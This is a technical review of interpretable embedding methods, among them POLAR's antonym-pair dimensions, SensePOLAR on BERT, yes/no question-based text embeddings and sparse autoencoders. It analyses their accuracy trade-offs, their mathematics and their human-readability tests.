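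Mathew and colleagues also tested no other method. The most useful comparison would have been to rank the same 1,468 pairs by plain projection, which would show whether the pseudoinverse makes the dimensions easier or harder for people to interpret. The 87.6% also can't be compared with SPINE's 75% on the intrusion test. Guessing gives 50% in the POLAR test and 20% in the intrusion test, and the POLAR test starts from a word and its top dimensions instead of a dimension and its top words. The POLAR test covers only five values per word, and most of the other 1,463 are not zero because POLAR vectors are not sparse.

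Mathew and colleagues acknowledge that the method sometimes fails, citing the word *unlock* as an example. Failures are hard to avoid with a fixed list of antonym pairs, because the program has to represent every word using those pairs, and some pair will always have the largest value even if none suits the word.

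## Choosing fewer antonym pairs: by variance, by orthogonality or at random

POLAR's full vectors have 1,468 numbers per word, one for each antonym pair, and many of the pairs overlap in meaning. Mathew and colleagues collected 4,192 pairs from two existing datasets and removed the duplicates. They then tried keeping only some of the pairs, chosen by variance, by orthogonality or at random. Using fewer pairs makes the vectors shorter, and with fewer than 300 independent pairs, the words in a kept pair such as *hot* and *cold* differ only on that pair's dimension. It saves little time, since computing the pseudoinverse for the whole list takes less than five seconds.

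### The three selection rules

Each rule picks $K$ pairs from the full list. The program then computes new POLAR vectors from those pairs alone.

- **Random selection** draws $K$ pairs at random. Mathew and colleagues repeated this with different draws and averaged the results.
- **Variance maximisation** projects every word in the vocabulary onto each antonym direction, computes the variance of the resulting values, and keeps the $K$ pairs with the highest variance.
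- **Orthogonality maximisation** starts with the highest-variance pair. It then adds one pair at a time, always the one that is "maximally orthogonal" to those already chosen.

The variance rule doesn't account for overlap between antonym pairs. If *good–bad* has a high variance, *positive–negative* probably does too, and the rule will keep both even if their directions are nearly the same. The rule also favours opposites whose vectors are far apart, unless the program scales all directions to the same length, because doubling the length of an antonym direction quadruples the variance of the projections.

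The orthogonality rule has a bigger problem. If $O$ is the set of directions already chosen and $P$ the set of candidates, the published formula picks

$$z = \underset{a \in P}{\arg\min}\; \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O} o \cdot a$$

Orthogonal directions have a dot product of 0, but the formula selects the lowest value, and dot products can be negative. Suppose *good* minus *bad* is (1, 0), *kind* minus *cruel* is (0.8, 0.6) and *fast* minus *slow* is (0, 1). After choosing *good–bad*, the program gives *kind–cruel* a score of 0.8 and *fast–slow* a score of 0, so it correctly adds *fast–slow*. But if the list has *cruel–kind* instead of *kind–cruel*, the direction is (−0.8, −0.6) and the score is −0.8. The program then adds that pair instead of *fast–slow*, although it overlaps with *good–bad* as much as before.

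Averaging makes this worse because positive and negative overlaps cancel. If the program has chosen (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the candidates (0, 0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71, 0) both score 0. Only (0, 0, 1) adds anything new, since the other is a combination of the two directions already chosen. In general, the average of the dot products equals the dot product with the average direction, so the program compares each candidate with only one vector, however many pairs it has chosen.

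Squaring the dot products before averaging would solve both problems, but the POLAR paper doesn't mention squares or absolute values. Its pseudocode also has errors. It compares candidates with each other instead of with the chosen pairs, and it can add several pairs in one round. The experiments may well have used a corrected version, but the results for this rule are still weak evidence of how well orthogonal pairs would perform.

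A 300-dimensional space contains at most 300 mutually orthogonal directions, whatever rule is used to select them. If a combination $c_1a_1 + \cdots + c_Ka_K$ of such directions is zero, taking its dot product with any $a_j$ gives $c_j\lVert a_j\rVert^2 = 0$, so every $c_j$ must be 0. The directions are therefore independent, and a 300-dimensional space has room for only 300 independent directions. Many more directions can be *nearly* orthogonal. For example, 1,000 directions can be arranged in 300 dimensions so that the typical cosine between two of them is only about 0.05, an angle of 87 degrees, though real antonym pairs overlap far more than that.

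### Accuracy with 100 to 1,000 pairs

Mathew and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of pairs for eight tasks. One of them, capturing discriminative attributes, is to decide whether a property distinguishes one thing from another, as *red* distinguishes *apple* from *banana*. The property is judged to do so if its cosine similarity is higher with the first word than with the second. With all the pairs, POLAR scored 62.8% on this task with Word2Vec and 63.8% with GloVe, within about a percentage point of the original vectors.

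The table shows roughly how many antonym pairs POLAR used when it came close to the original vectors, based on Mathew and colleagues' description of the plots.

| Task | How the program answers | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | trained classifier | about 200 |
| Sports news, religion news, question type, noun phrase bracketing | trained classifier | fewer than 400 |
| Computer news | trained classifier | about 400 |
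| Discriminative attributes | cosines | about 400 |
| Word analogy | cosines | about 600 |

The caption to the plots gives a more optimistic figure of 200 for every task except analogy. The two figures probably differ because they use different standards for what counts as close. The paper sets no threshold and gives no table of scores for the smaller sizes. The plots also omit word similarity, the test on which POLAR changed the scores most.

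Choosing antonym pairs by variance or orthogonality seemed to work better than choosing them at random when very few pairs were kept. With more pairs, the three methods did about equally well. Each news task has fewer than 800 test articles, so differences of about a point between the methods would mean little.

The figure of 200 may have little to do with antonyms. *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* (2019) tested GloVe vectors on nine sentence classification tasks, adding principal components in order of variance. Accuracy levelled off at around 200 of the 300 components on all nine tasks.

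### Why a random choice does so well

Suppose the program keeps $K$ independent pairs, with $K$ below 300, and puts their directions into the matrix $A$. A word with the original vector $x$ gets the POLAR vector

$$e = (A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}x$$

and the vector rebuilt from it is

$$Ae = A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}x$$

This is the projection of $x$ onto the $K$-dimensional subspace that the chosen directions span. The POLAR vector contains exactly the same information as this projection, so any pairs that span the same subspace preserve the same information. For example, the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) keep the first two numbers of a vector and lose the third, and so do (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0). A linear classifier with unrestricted weights would do equally well with either set.

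A selection rule can therefore help such a classifier only by finding a better subspace, and a random one is already quite good. If a subspace of $K$ dimensions points in a completely random direction, it keeps on average $K/300$ of the squared distance between two words. Shrinking all the distances by the same factor does no harm, since a classifier can use larger weights. The harm comes from distances that shrink by more or less than the average, and the typical size of this error, relative to the average, is

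$$\sqrt{\frac{2(300-K)}{302\,K}}$$

This is 6% for 200 dimensions, 12% for 100 and 44% for ten. With 200 random dimensions, the words keep nearly the same arrangement. With ten, some words that were far apart end up close together, and choosing the dimensions carefully can make a real difference.

The vectors of opposites tend to differ along directions in which the whole vocabulary varies, so even $K$ antonym pairs chosen at random probably capture more of the differences between words than the $K/300$ expected from random directions.

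With more than 300 pairs, the original vector is normally recoverable whichever rule is used to choose them. As this would suggest, the three rules perform alike at large sizes, and most classification tasks need no more than 400 pairs.

Random projection shortens vectors by projecting them onto a random subspace. It has been a standard method since William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that it can approximately preserve all the distances among a set of points if the subspace has enough dimensions. The guarantee requires too many dimensions to be useful here. A common version needs nearly 10,000 to keep every squared distance among 100,000 words within 10% of its original value. Classifiers need a much weaker guarantee, because they average many words and can tolerate large distortions in the distances between some pairs.

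### Removing random dimensions from text embeddings

Recent studies have tested the cruder method of deleting some of the numbers in text embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes for a whole sentence or document. If the axes are arbitrary, this amounts to projecting the vectors onto a random subspace.

In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) deleted a random half of the dimensions from six kinds of text embedding. They tested the shortened embeddings on 14 retrieval datasets, where the task is to find the documents that best match a query, and 12 classification datasets. They averaged the scores over ten random draws and compared them with the scores from keeping the same number of principal components. The table shows the percentage of the original score that remained.

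| Embedding | Retrieval, random | Retrieval, PCA | Classification, random | Classification, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 97.7 | 99.4 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| Contriever | 87.3 | 77.3 | 95.4 | 98.5 |
| E5-large | 95.9 | 90.6 | 97.7 | 99.8 |
| E5-Mistral | 99.6 | 100.6 | 98.2 | 100.4 |
| MiniLM | 94.6 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Sentence-T5 | 95.9 | 100.2 | 97.8 | 99.9 |

Deleting half of the dimensions at random lowered the classification score by about 3% on average, while PCA lowered it by less than half a percent. Choosing by variance is therefore somewhat better than choosing at random for classification, as POLAR's results at small sizes also suggest. In retrieval, random deletion did better than PCA for two of the six embeddings. Contriever's retrieval score fell by 12.7%, more than the 10% maximum stated in the paper's abstract.

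Takeshita and colleagues explain why the losses are small by arguing that some dimensions, which they call degrading, lower the score when present. When they removed the 1,024 dimensions of E5-large one at a time, the average classification score rose in 430 cases. But all these scores lay within 0.001 of one another, and if a single dimension hardly matters, many will look harmful by chance. Removing all the degrading dimensions together did improve retrieval with Sentence-T5, so some may be truly harmful. However, the researchers seem to have identified and tested them on the same datasets. Random projection offers a simpler explanation. By the same formula as before, deleting half of 1,024 dimensions distorts squared distances by only about 4%.

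It doesn't seem to matter much which dimensions are removed. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports essentially the same results from keeping the first $d$ dimensions as from keeping a random $d$. *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary embeddings with Matryoshka-trained ones after cutting dimensions from the end. Matryoshka training teaches a network to produce vectors whose first 64, 128 or 256 numbers also work on their own. It clearly helped only when about 80% or more of the dimensions were removed. With smaller cuts, the ordinary embeddings usually did better.

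Retrieval is more sensitive to shortening than classification. In *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization*, Ponel, Polignano and colleagues (2026) shortened Matryoshka embeddings from 1,024 numbers to as few as eight. With 64 numbers, classification kept 87% of its original score and retrieval kept 67%. With eight, classification kept 53% and retrieval kept 6%. These embeddings are designed to be shortened, so the figures are weak evidence about random removal, but the pattern resembles POLAR's, where analogies needed the most pairs. Retrieval and analogies both require finding the right item among very many candidates, and a small distortion can rank a wrong one above it.

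This robustness has exceptions. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) removed random directions from models that match images with text. Accuracy fell sharply for one version of CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, but rose slightly for a version of SigLIP2. Removing the same number of directions identified as noise did no harm. Takeshita and colleagues also deleted half of the final internal vector that the language model Llama 3.1 8B uses to choose each next word. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 76% to about 1%, probably because a solution takes many words and one wrong word can ruin it.

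### Why POLAR fails near 300 pairs

Unlike simple deletion, POLAR produces enormous, unreliable values when the number of antonym pairs is close to 300, the length of the original vectors.

Two dimensions are enough to show why. Suppose there are two antonym directions of length 1, (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.0999), which are less than six degrees apart. To rebuild the word (0, 1), the program has to solve

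$$e_1 + 0.995\,e_2 = 0, \qquad 0.0999\,e_2 = 1$$

The solution is $e_1 \approx -9.96$ and $e_2 \approx 10.01$. These values are large even though the word vector has length 1 and is almost at right angles to both directions. The two directions almost cancel, and only the small remainder points towards the word, so large amounts of both are needed. The values are also very sensitive to small changes. If the two directions were half as far apart, the values would be about −20 and 20.

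Besides near-duplicates like these, another cause can be a new direction that nearly coincides with a combination of many earlier ones. In 300 dimensions, after 100 random directions of length 1, the part of the next one that lies outside their span has length 0.82. After 299, that part has a length of only about 0.06, and the program has to use it to rebuild everything that the other directions miss.

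Adding still more pairs solves the problem, because the pseudoinverse can then rebuild the word with small values. If the example also had the direction (0, 1), the pseudoinverse would give the word the values −0.05, 0.05 and 0.995.

Random-matrix theory predicts how severe the problem is for each number of pairs. POLAR stretches some directions of the original space more than others. The table shows the ratio of the greatest to the least stretching of squared lengths, for random antonym directions in 300 dimensions. With fewer than 300 pairs, the ratio covers only the directions that POLAR keeps.

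| Number of pairs | Greatest stretching divided by least |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 14 |
| 200 | about 100 |
| 290 | about 10,000 |
| 300 | about 1,000,000 |
| 400 | about 200 |
| 600 | about 35 |
| 1,468 | about 7 |

Real antonym directions overlap more than random ones, so the true ratios are probably higher. The table may explain why analogies need about 600 pairs. With 400 pairs the vectors contain all the original information, but a few heavily stretched directions dominate the cosines. A trained classifier can compensate by giving those directions less weight.

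Mathew and colleagues left sizes around 300 out of their plots, calling the problem a minor inconvenience because both smaller and larger sizes work. That is reasonable for anyone who wants to use POLAR, but it omits the most natural comparison with the original vectors, which also have 300 dimensions.

They mention regularisation as a possible remedy but did not try it. The usual form, ridge regression, adds an L2 penalty on the values and minimises

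$$\lVert x - Ae\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert e\rVert^2$$

In the two-direction example, setting $\lambda$ to 0.01 reduces the values from about −10 and 10 to −3.3 and 3.4. However, the word vector rebuilt from them is (0.03, 0.34) instead of (0, 1), so it loses about two thirds of its length. A smaller $\lambda$ would preserve more of the length but leave the values larger.

The alternative is to choose pairs whose directions aren't close to linear combinations of one another. At each step, a program could add the pair whose direction has the largest component outside the span of those already chosen. This would also avoid the flaws in the published orthogonality rule, because opposite signs can't cancel and each pair adds something new. But if the list contains too few distinct contrasts to fill 300 dimensions, this could only postpone the problem.

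### What orthogonal pairs do for a reader

Orthogonal pairs matter more for interpreting the vectors than for accuracy, because they stop a word's value on one pair from depending on the other pairs. For example, if *good–bad* is at (1, 0) and *kind–cruel* is at (0.8, 0.6), as before, and *gentle* is also at (0.8, 0.6), then the POLAR values of *gentle* are 0 for *good–bad* and 1 for *kind–cruel*, so it looks neither good nor bad. Without *kind–cruel* on the list, its value for *good–bad* would be 0.8.

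With *fast–slow* at (0, 1) as the other pair, the value for *good–bad* is 0.8 whether or not *fast–slow* is on the list. This holds for any set of orthogonal directions, because $A^{\top}A$ then has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, and the formula for each value reduces to

$$e_i = \frac{a_i \cdot x}{\lVert a_i\rVert^2}$$

which involves no other pair. Without orthogonality, and with fewer than 300 independent pairs, the value is

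$$e_i = \frac{r_i \cdot x}{\lVert r_i\rVert^2}$$

where $r_i$ is the part of $a_i$ at right angles to all the other chosen directions. In the example, $r_1$ is (0.36, −0.48). The dimension called *good–bad* really measures how good a word is beyond what its kindness would predict, which is a different and less obvious property.

The cosine between $a_i$ and $r_i$ shows how well a dimension's name fits what the dimension measures. For random directions it is about 0.82 with 100 pairs, 0.58 with 200 and 0.19 with 290. It rises again above 300, to about 0.71 with 600 pairs and 0.89 with all 1,468. At 200 pairs, where accuracy on most classification tasks is already good, the names may fit only loosely. Real pairs overlap more than random directions do, so their cosines are probably lower.

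Accuracy does not reveal this. *Good–bad* and *kind–cruel* span the same plane as *good–bad* and *fast–slow*, so a linear classifier can make the same predictions with either set, but a reader would describe *gentle* differently depending on the set.

The problem affects the explanations that POLAR is supposed to make possible. Mathew and colleagues trained a random forest to tell Christian from atheist news articles and explained its output with LIME, a program that estimates which inputs influenced a prediction. One article that the classifier labelled Christian had a value of −0.15 on *criminal–pastor*, which they read as leaning towards *pastor*. That reading is plausible, but the size of the value, and possibly its sign, would change if the other pairs on the list were different.

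Shortening the list also removes names that readers need. In the human test of POLAR, annotators agreed on an average of only two or three of the five pairs that best described a word, so a few pairs account for most of what people recognise in it. If the program keeps 200 of the 1,468 pairs at random, a word's best pair has only a 14% chance of being kept, and there is about a 48% chance that all of its top five are dropped. A similar pair may fill the gap, as *warm–cool* could for *hot–cold*, but a rule that avoids overlapping pairs is more likely to remove such substitutes. Mathew and colleagues did not repeat the human test for the shorter lists, so it is still unknown how much readability each rule preserves.

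## Interpretable dimensions for contextual models and whole texts

Word2Vec and GloVe give each word a single vector that covers all its senses. This causes a problem for POLAR, because the words that name its dimensions also have several senses. The vector for *right* combines the direction with the opposite of *wrong*, so POLAR gives *correct* a high value on *left–right*, as Engler and colleagues point out. Word2Sense can list several senses of a word, but its vector for *tie* is the same in a sentence about football as in one about clothes.

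Averaging word vectors to represent a text causes a similar problem. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Most people in the world like Apple." Adding "do not" before "like" reverses the meaning but barely changes the average.

Contextual language models compute a new vector for every occurrence of a word. BERT, which Google released in 2018, first looks up a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word. Each of its 12 layers then adjusts every vector using the others in the text. The *right* in "turn right" therefore gets a different vector from the *right* in "the right answer". Each vector has 768 numbers, which are no easier to interpret than the 300 in a Word2Vec vector.

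### SensePOLAR: opposite senses instead of opposite words

SensePOLAR applies POLAR's change of basis to BERT, but builds each dimension from two opposite senses:

1. Take pairs of opposite senses from WordNet, which lists each sense of a word separately. Engler and colleagues used the 1,763 pairs that had example sentences for both senses.
2. Run BERT on the example sentences, such as "A strange sound came from the right side", and take the vector of the word in question. If a sense has several example sentences, average the results.
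3. Build antonym directions from these sense vectors and apply the pseudoinverse, as in POLAR. Any word in any sentence then gets a value on each of the 1,763 pairs.

One suitable sentence per sense is usually enough, because BERT's vectors for the same sense tend to lie close together. Some sentences are unsuitable, such as WordNet's example for *undock*, "we docked at noon", which WordNet also uses for the opposite sense.

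The method separates the senses of *right* fairly well. In "he went to the right", the pair for direction ranks first and the pair for correctness 44th. In "his argument is right", correctness ranks first and direction 38th. The method does less well on "film rights", where the pair for lawfulness ranks only ninth.

Some dimension values reflect what people write about more than what they believe. In BERT, *doctor* falls close to *guilty* on the *innocent–guilty* dimension, perhaps because news stories rarely mention doctors for being innocent.

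### What the change of dimensions does to BERT's accuracy

Engler and colleagues tested SensePOLAR on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. For each task, they started with a BERT model and a small output network that had already been trained on that task. They froze BERT, converted its output to SensePOLAR vectors and trained a new first layer for the output network. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except those for grammar and sentence similarity, which are correlations multiplied by 100.

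| Task | Training examples | BERT | SensePOLAR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? (MNLI) | 393,000 | 84.49 | 84.04 | −0.45 |
| Do two questions ask the same thing? (QQP) | 364,000 | 90.59 | 90.15 | −0.44 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 105,000 | 91.54 | 91.58 | +0.04 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 67,000 | 91.51 | 91.40 | −0.11 |
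| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 8,500 | 56.62 | 55.05 | −1.57 |
| How similar are two sentences? (STS-B) | 7,000 | 89.03 | 84.17 | −4.86 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 3,700 | 84.31 | 82.84 | −1.47 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 2,500 | 63.18 | 59.93 | −3.25 |
| What does a pronoun refer to? (WNLI) | 634 | 56.34 | 56.34 | 0 |

The average loss is 0.2 points on the four tasks with the most training examples and 2.8 points on the next four. On the pronoun task, both versions do only as well as always giving the more common answer.

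The losses are small when there is plenty of training data, for the same reason as with POLAR. The 1,763 antonym directions almost certainly span all 768 dimensions, so the vectors have lost no information, and a new first layer could in principle reproduce the old one's predictions exactly. But the new layer has more than twice as many weights to learn, which is harder with a few thousand examples.

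Most of the losses on small datasets could be due to chance. The drop on RTE, for example, corresponds to nine more wrong answers out of 277. Only the drop on sentence similarity is clearly too large to be chance. Retraining may also have caused some of the losses, since the original output network was trained together with BERT and the new layer was not. Training a new layer on the unmodified vectors would have settled this, but Engler and colleagues don't report such a test.

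On SQuAD, where a program has to find the answer to a question in a passage, the change is negligible. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 86.92% to 86.85% on the first version of the test and rose from 80.88% to 81.06% on the second, which includes questions with no answer.

Engler and colleagues also used BERT's vectors as fixed inputs for the three news tasks. Average accuracy fell by 2.3 points with a support vector machine and by 0.9 with a small neural network. The biggest drop was on religion news with the support vector machine, from 89.1% to 84.8%, though the published table marks it with an upward arrow. The neural network gained 1.4 points on the same task, so the drop probably came from how the support vector machine handled the new distances.

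### Whether people recognise the senses

The human test copied POLAR's, this time with 15 common words, each shown in a short context to three people. SensePOLAR's top pair was among their five choices 87.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both of the top two were among them 55.8% of the time, compared with 22% for guessing. (The text of the paper gives about 65% for the top two, but its table has 0.558.)

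The 87.6% is identical to POLAR's result. Fifteen words can't produce exactly that percentage if each counts once, so the last digit doesn't mean much. The wrong pairs are also too easy to reject, as they were in POLAR's test.

A second experiment tested what is new about SensePOLAR. People saw a word's ten strongest pairs, with its values on them, and chose which of two dictionary senses the word had in a sentence they couldn't see. They were right about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Engler and colleagues picked these words by hand, so the figure for ordinary words could be lower.

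### Texts as answers to yes/no questions

SensePOLAR describes one word at a time. To describe a whole text, several groups have used vectors in which each dimension is the answer to a yes/no question, 1 for yes and 0 for no. In an example from Sun and colleagues, three questions ask whether an article is about AI, sports or food, and the text "Apple is a technology company" becomes (1, 0, 0).

In an early version from 2023, medical experts wrote the questions for sorting patients' notes. QAEmb (2024) had a language model write them, to predict brain activity from the words a person was hearing. Sun and colleagues found that questions written this way were often too general, and that many had the answer yes for almost any text. Their own method looks for questions that set a group of texts apart:

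1. Convert 6.8 million texts into dense vectors with AnglE, an existing text-embedding model, and sort them into 5,000 clusters.
2. For each cluster, show a language model 6 texts from the cluster, 18 from neighbouring clusters and 18 from elsewhere. Ask for ten questions with the answer yes for the first 6 and no for the other 36.
3. Try each question on a few more texts. Its quality is the share of yes answers inside the cluster minus the share outside.
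4. Keep the best questions from each cluster and drop near-duplicates, which leaves 9,614.

The neighbouring clusters matter most when choosing a question. "Does the animal use echolocation to navigate and hunt?" separates whales and dolphins from sharks, giraffes and eagles, while "Does it live in water?" fails to exclude the sharks.

Having GPT-4o-mini answer 10,000 questions about 8.8 million passages would cost about $245,000. Sun and colleagues instead trained small networks to predict its answers from AnglE's vectors, for about $41. The predictions match GPT-4o-mini's answers 96% of the time, but always answering no would match 88% of the time. Only 74% of the networks' yes answers match GPT-4o-mini's, so about a quarter of them may be wrong.

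All the answers come from AnglE's vectors and can't contain anything those vectors lack, so AnglE is the right baseline for measuring how much accuracy is lost by using the questions. On sentence similarity, the average rank correlation (multiplied by 100) was 77.6 for the questions and 85.9 for AnglE. The questions scored 35.5 on clustering, compared with AnglE's 42.1, and 30.3 on retrieval, about half of AnglE's 60.0. They still beat averaged GloVe vectors on all three tasks, with the largest lead, 15 points, on similarity.

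### The reader's cognitive load

A vector with 9,614 readable dimensions is still a lot to read. Sun and colleagues measured the effort with what they call cognitive load, the number of questions with the answer yes for both texts in a comparison:

$$L(u,v) = \sum_i u_i v_i$$

This is also the top half of the cosine similarity. If the two texts have $n_u$ and $n_v$ yes answers, then

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{L(u,v)}{\sqrt{n_u\,n_v}}$$

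For example, if two texts have 4 and 9 yes answers and share 3 of them, their load is 3 and their cosine is 3/6, or 0.5. The load excludes the seven questions answered yes for only one text. Those questions lower the cosine, so the load understates how much a person would have to read to explain the whole score.

On the similarity datasets, Sun and colleagues' questions had an average load of 449, and few people would read that many questions to find out why two sentences are alike. Questions written in the style of QAEmb had an average load of 1,467. A vector that records which word pieces a text contains had a load of 6, but its similarity score was only 56.2.

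Using fewer questions reduces the load, as does requiring a higher predicted probability before counting an answer as yes. Both eventually lower the scores, but using fewer questions makes little difference to similarity scores until there are fewer than about 3,000.

### Questions in a hierarchy

Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) looked for a better compromise in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*. They sorted the same 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, split each cluster into five, and did the same to the resulting clusters twice more. Writing questions for the clusters at each stage gave four levels, from 213 broad questions to 13,914 detailed ones.

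They also linked each detailed question to a broader one. A separate language model estimated which question from the parent cluster was most likely to be answered yes whenever the detailed one was. For instance, a question about a genus or species of flies could link to one about insects.

The table compares the levels with dense vectors. An answer counts as yes if its predicted probability is above 0.5. Retrieval scores are averages over six datasets instead of the seven that Sun and colleagues used.

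| Vectors | Questions | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE (dense) | none | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| GloVe, averaged (dense) | none | 62.7 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| Questions without levels | 16,419 | 79.3 | 38.2 | 30.9 |
| Level 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Level 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Level 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| Level 1 | 213 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |

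Even the most detailed level scores 6.7 points below AnglE on similarity, 4.1 on clustering and 24.6 on retrieval. The gap is largest on retrieval, probably because many passages can share the same answers to thousands of general questions.

Oda and colleagues plotted these scores against cognitive load, which they extended to clustering and retrieval. For clustering, load is the number of questions answered yes for every text in the cluster. For retrieval, it is the number answered yes for both the query and the top passage. Higher scores came with higher loads at every threshold they tried. They consider level 3 the best balance because load rises steeply between levels 3 and 4. That is reasonable for similarity and clustering, where the fourth level adds about a point or less, but on retrieval it adds 4.3 points.

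The links between levels reduce the load further without changing any score, because the program still compares texts by the detailed questions but shows the reader the broader ones. If two texts share yes answers to three detailed questions, and two of these link to the same broad question, the load falls from 3 to 2.

This makes the explanation shorter but less exact. In one example, where both texts were about low blood pressure, the reader would see "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" instead of a detailed question about whether the information concerned health or medical conditions. The replacement is vaguer and not quite equivalent. For many pairs of levels, the broader question probably follows from the detailed one in just over two thirds of cases, so a fair number of replacements may mislead. Oda and colleagues did not test whether people understand the shorter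 explanations better, and they acknowledge that their method needs a fuller human evaluation.

They also compared equal numbers of broad and detailed questions by drawing a random sample from the deeper levels. With a threshold of 0.3, the level made little difference to similarity scores. With a threshold of 0.7, the broad questions did better, especially when there were few of them, because the answer to most detailed questions was then "no" for almost every text.

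### Concepts from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns its dimensions from data, and a language model then names them. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a toolkit for analysing collections of texts this way. The autoencoder has the same basic design as SPINE's, but it takes the internal activations of a large language model as input instead of finished word vectors.

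To convert a text, the program runs Llama 3.3 70B on it and takes the layer 50 activations for every word or piece of a word. The autoencoder turns each of these into 65,536 values, most of them zero. For each dimension, the program keeps the highest value in the text. If a dimension for dogs has the values 0, 4.2 and 0 on three words, the text gets 4.2. The average would be 1.4, and would shrink further as words unrelated to dogs were added.

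A language model labels a dimension by comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't and describing what the first ten have in common, for example "mentions of dogs". The labels covered 61,521 of the dimensions, and Jiang and colleagues rewrote some of them when they needed more accurate ones.

They mainly compared the autoencoder with dense embeddings by searching for texts with a given property, such as a certain tone or style of reasoning. They used six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 queries for each, and a language model judged which texts matched. The autoencoder generally matched or beat the dense embeddings, and did best on chatbot conversations and other texts similar to its training data. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", dense embeddings returned a text about loops, while the autoencoder returned one that kept repeating "de la peur et".

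Readable dimensions also let a person choose what to group texts by. When Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems, dense embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money or travel times. Keeping only the 500 dimensions whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning" produced groups based on how the solutions were written. These groups were somewhat less distinct. A language model given only the group descriptions assigned an average of 68% of solutions to the right group, compared with 78% for the groups made from dense embeddings.

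These tests favor the autoencoder and omit the standard similarity and search benchmarks on which question-based vectors lost accuracy. Jiang and colleagues note that their vectors are not designed to represent similarity and take more computation than dense ones. On tweets labelled by sentiment or emotion, neither clusters of their vectors nor clusters of general-purpose dense embeddings matched the labels. An autoencoder may have many dimensions for kinds of sadness and few for surprise, and its clusters will then mostly separate kinds of sadness.

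### The cost of having fewer active dimensions

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, measured that loss on ordinary search. They trained four sparse autoencoders on the passage vectors of SimLM, a dense search model. Each autoencoder had 32 times as many dimensions as the original vectors, and the four allowed an average of 32, 48, 64 or 128 active (nonzero) dimensions per passage. They then rebuilt the dense vectors from the active dimensions and used them to search 8.8 million passages.

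The search score is the mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on, and 0 if it is not in the top ten. In the readability test, GPT-4.1 mini had to find the intruder among ten passages, nine of which had the highest values on a dimension. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Active dimensions | Search score | Share of dense score | Intruders found |
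|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.328 | 80% | 85.9% |
| 48 | 0.338 | 82% | 82.9% |
| 64 | 0.347 | 84% | 80.8% |
| 128 | 0.371 | 90% | 76.4% |
| Original dense vectors | 0.411 | 100% | not tested |

Few studies of word vectors include a trade-off curve like this one, which uses the same original vectors and test throughout. Each gain in readability comes with a loss in search quality. Going from 128 active dimensions to 32 raises the intrusion score by 9.5 points and lowers the search score by 0.043, in addition to the 0.040 lost at 128. The judge was a language model, so people might rate the four versions differently.

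The number of active dimensions doesn't by itself determine how much performance is lost. Question-based vectors often have hundreds of yes answers per text, yet they lost about half of AnglE's retrieval score. The datasets and dense models differ, but the autoencoder probably loses less because it is trained to preserve the original vector and records how strongly each concept applies, while each question gives only a yes or no.

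The score also depends on how the search uses the dimensions. Park and colleagues also searched with the active dimensions directly, giving more weight to concepts that occur in few passages. With about 23 concepts per passage, this scored 0.343, higher than the rebuilt vectors with 48. With about 65, it scored 0.368, or 90% of the dense score. BM25, a standard method that matches words, scored 0.183.

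The loss was larger on the 988 queries for which BM25 did not rank the right passage in its top 1,000, often because the query and the passage used different words, such as *womb* and *uterus*. On these queries, the version with 65 concepts scored 0.143, which is 77% of the dense vectors' 0.185.

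## Why the studies disagree about the same tests

The studies contradict each other most plainly on noun phrase bracketing, which four groups tested on the same 2,227 phrases. Faruqui and colleagues found that their sparse vectors, SPOWV, did better than the original vectors, and Park and colleagues found the same when they retested SPOWV. Subramanian and colleagues found that SPOWV did worse, by almost six points in one case, and Panigrahi and colleagues found no difference.

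| Study | Original vectors | SPOWV numbers per word | Phrase vector | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, SPOWV | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | GloVe | 3,000 | joined | 77.9 | 82.3 | +4.4 |
| Faruqui and colleagues | Word2Vec | 3,000 | joined | 80.1 | 81.6 | +1.5 |
| Park and colleagues | Word2Vec | 3,000 | averaged | 81.2 | 83.6 | +2.4 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe | 1,000 | joined | 73.1 | 70.3 | −2.8 |
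| Subramanian and colleagues | Word2Vec | 1,000 | joined | 78.1 | 72.2 | −5.9 |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | Word2Vec | not stated | joined | 68.6 | 68.7 | +0.1 |

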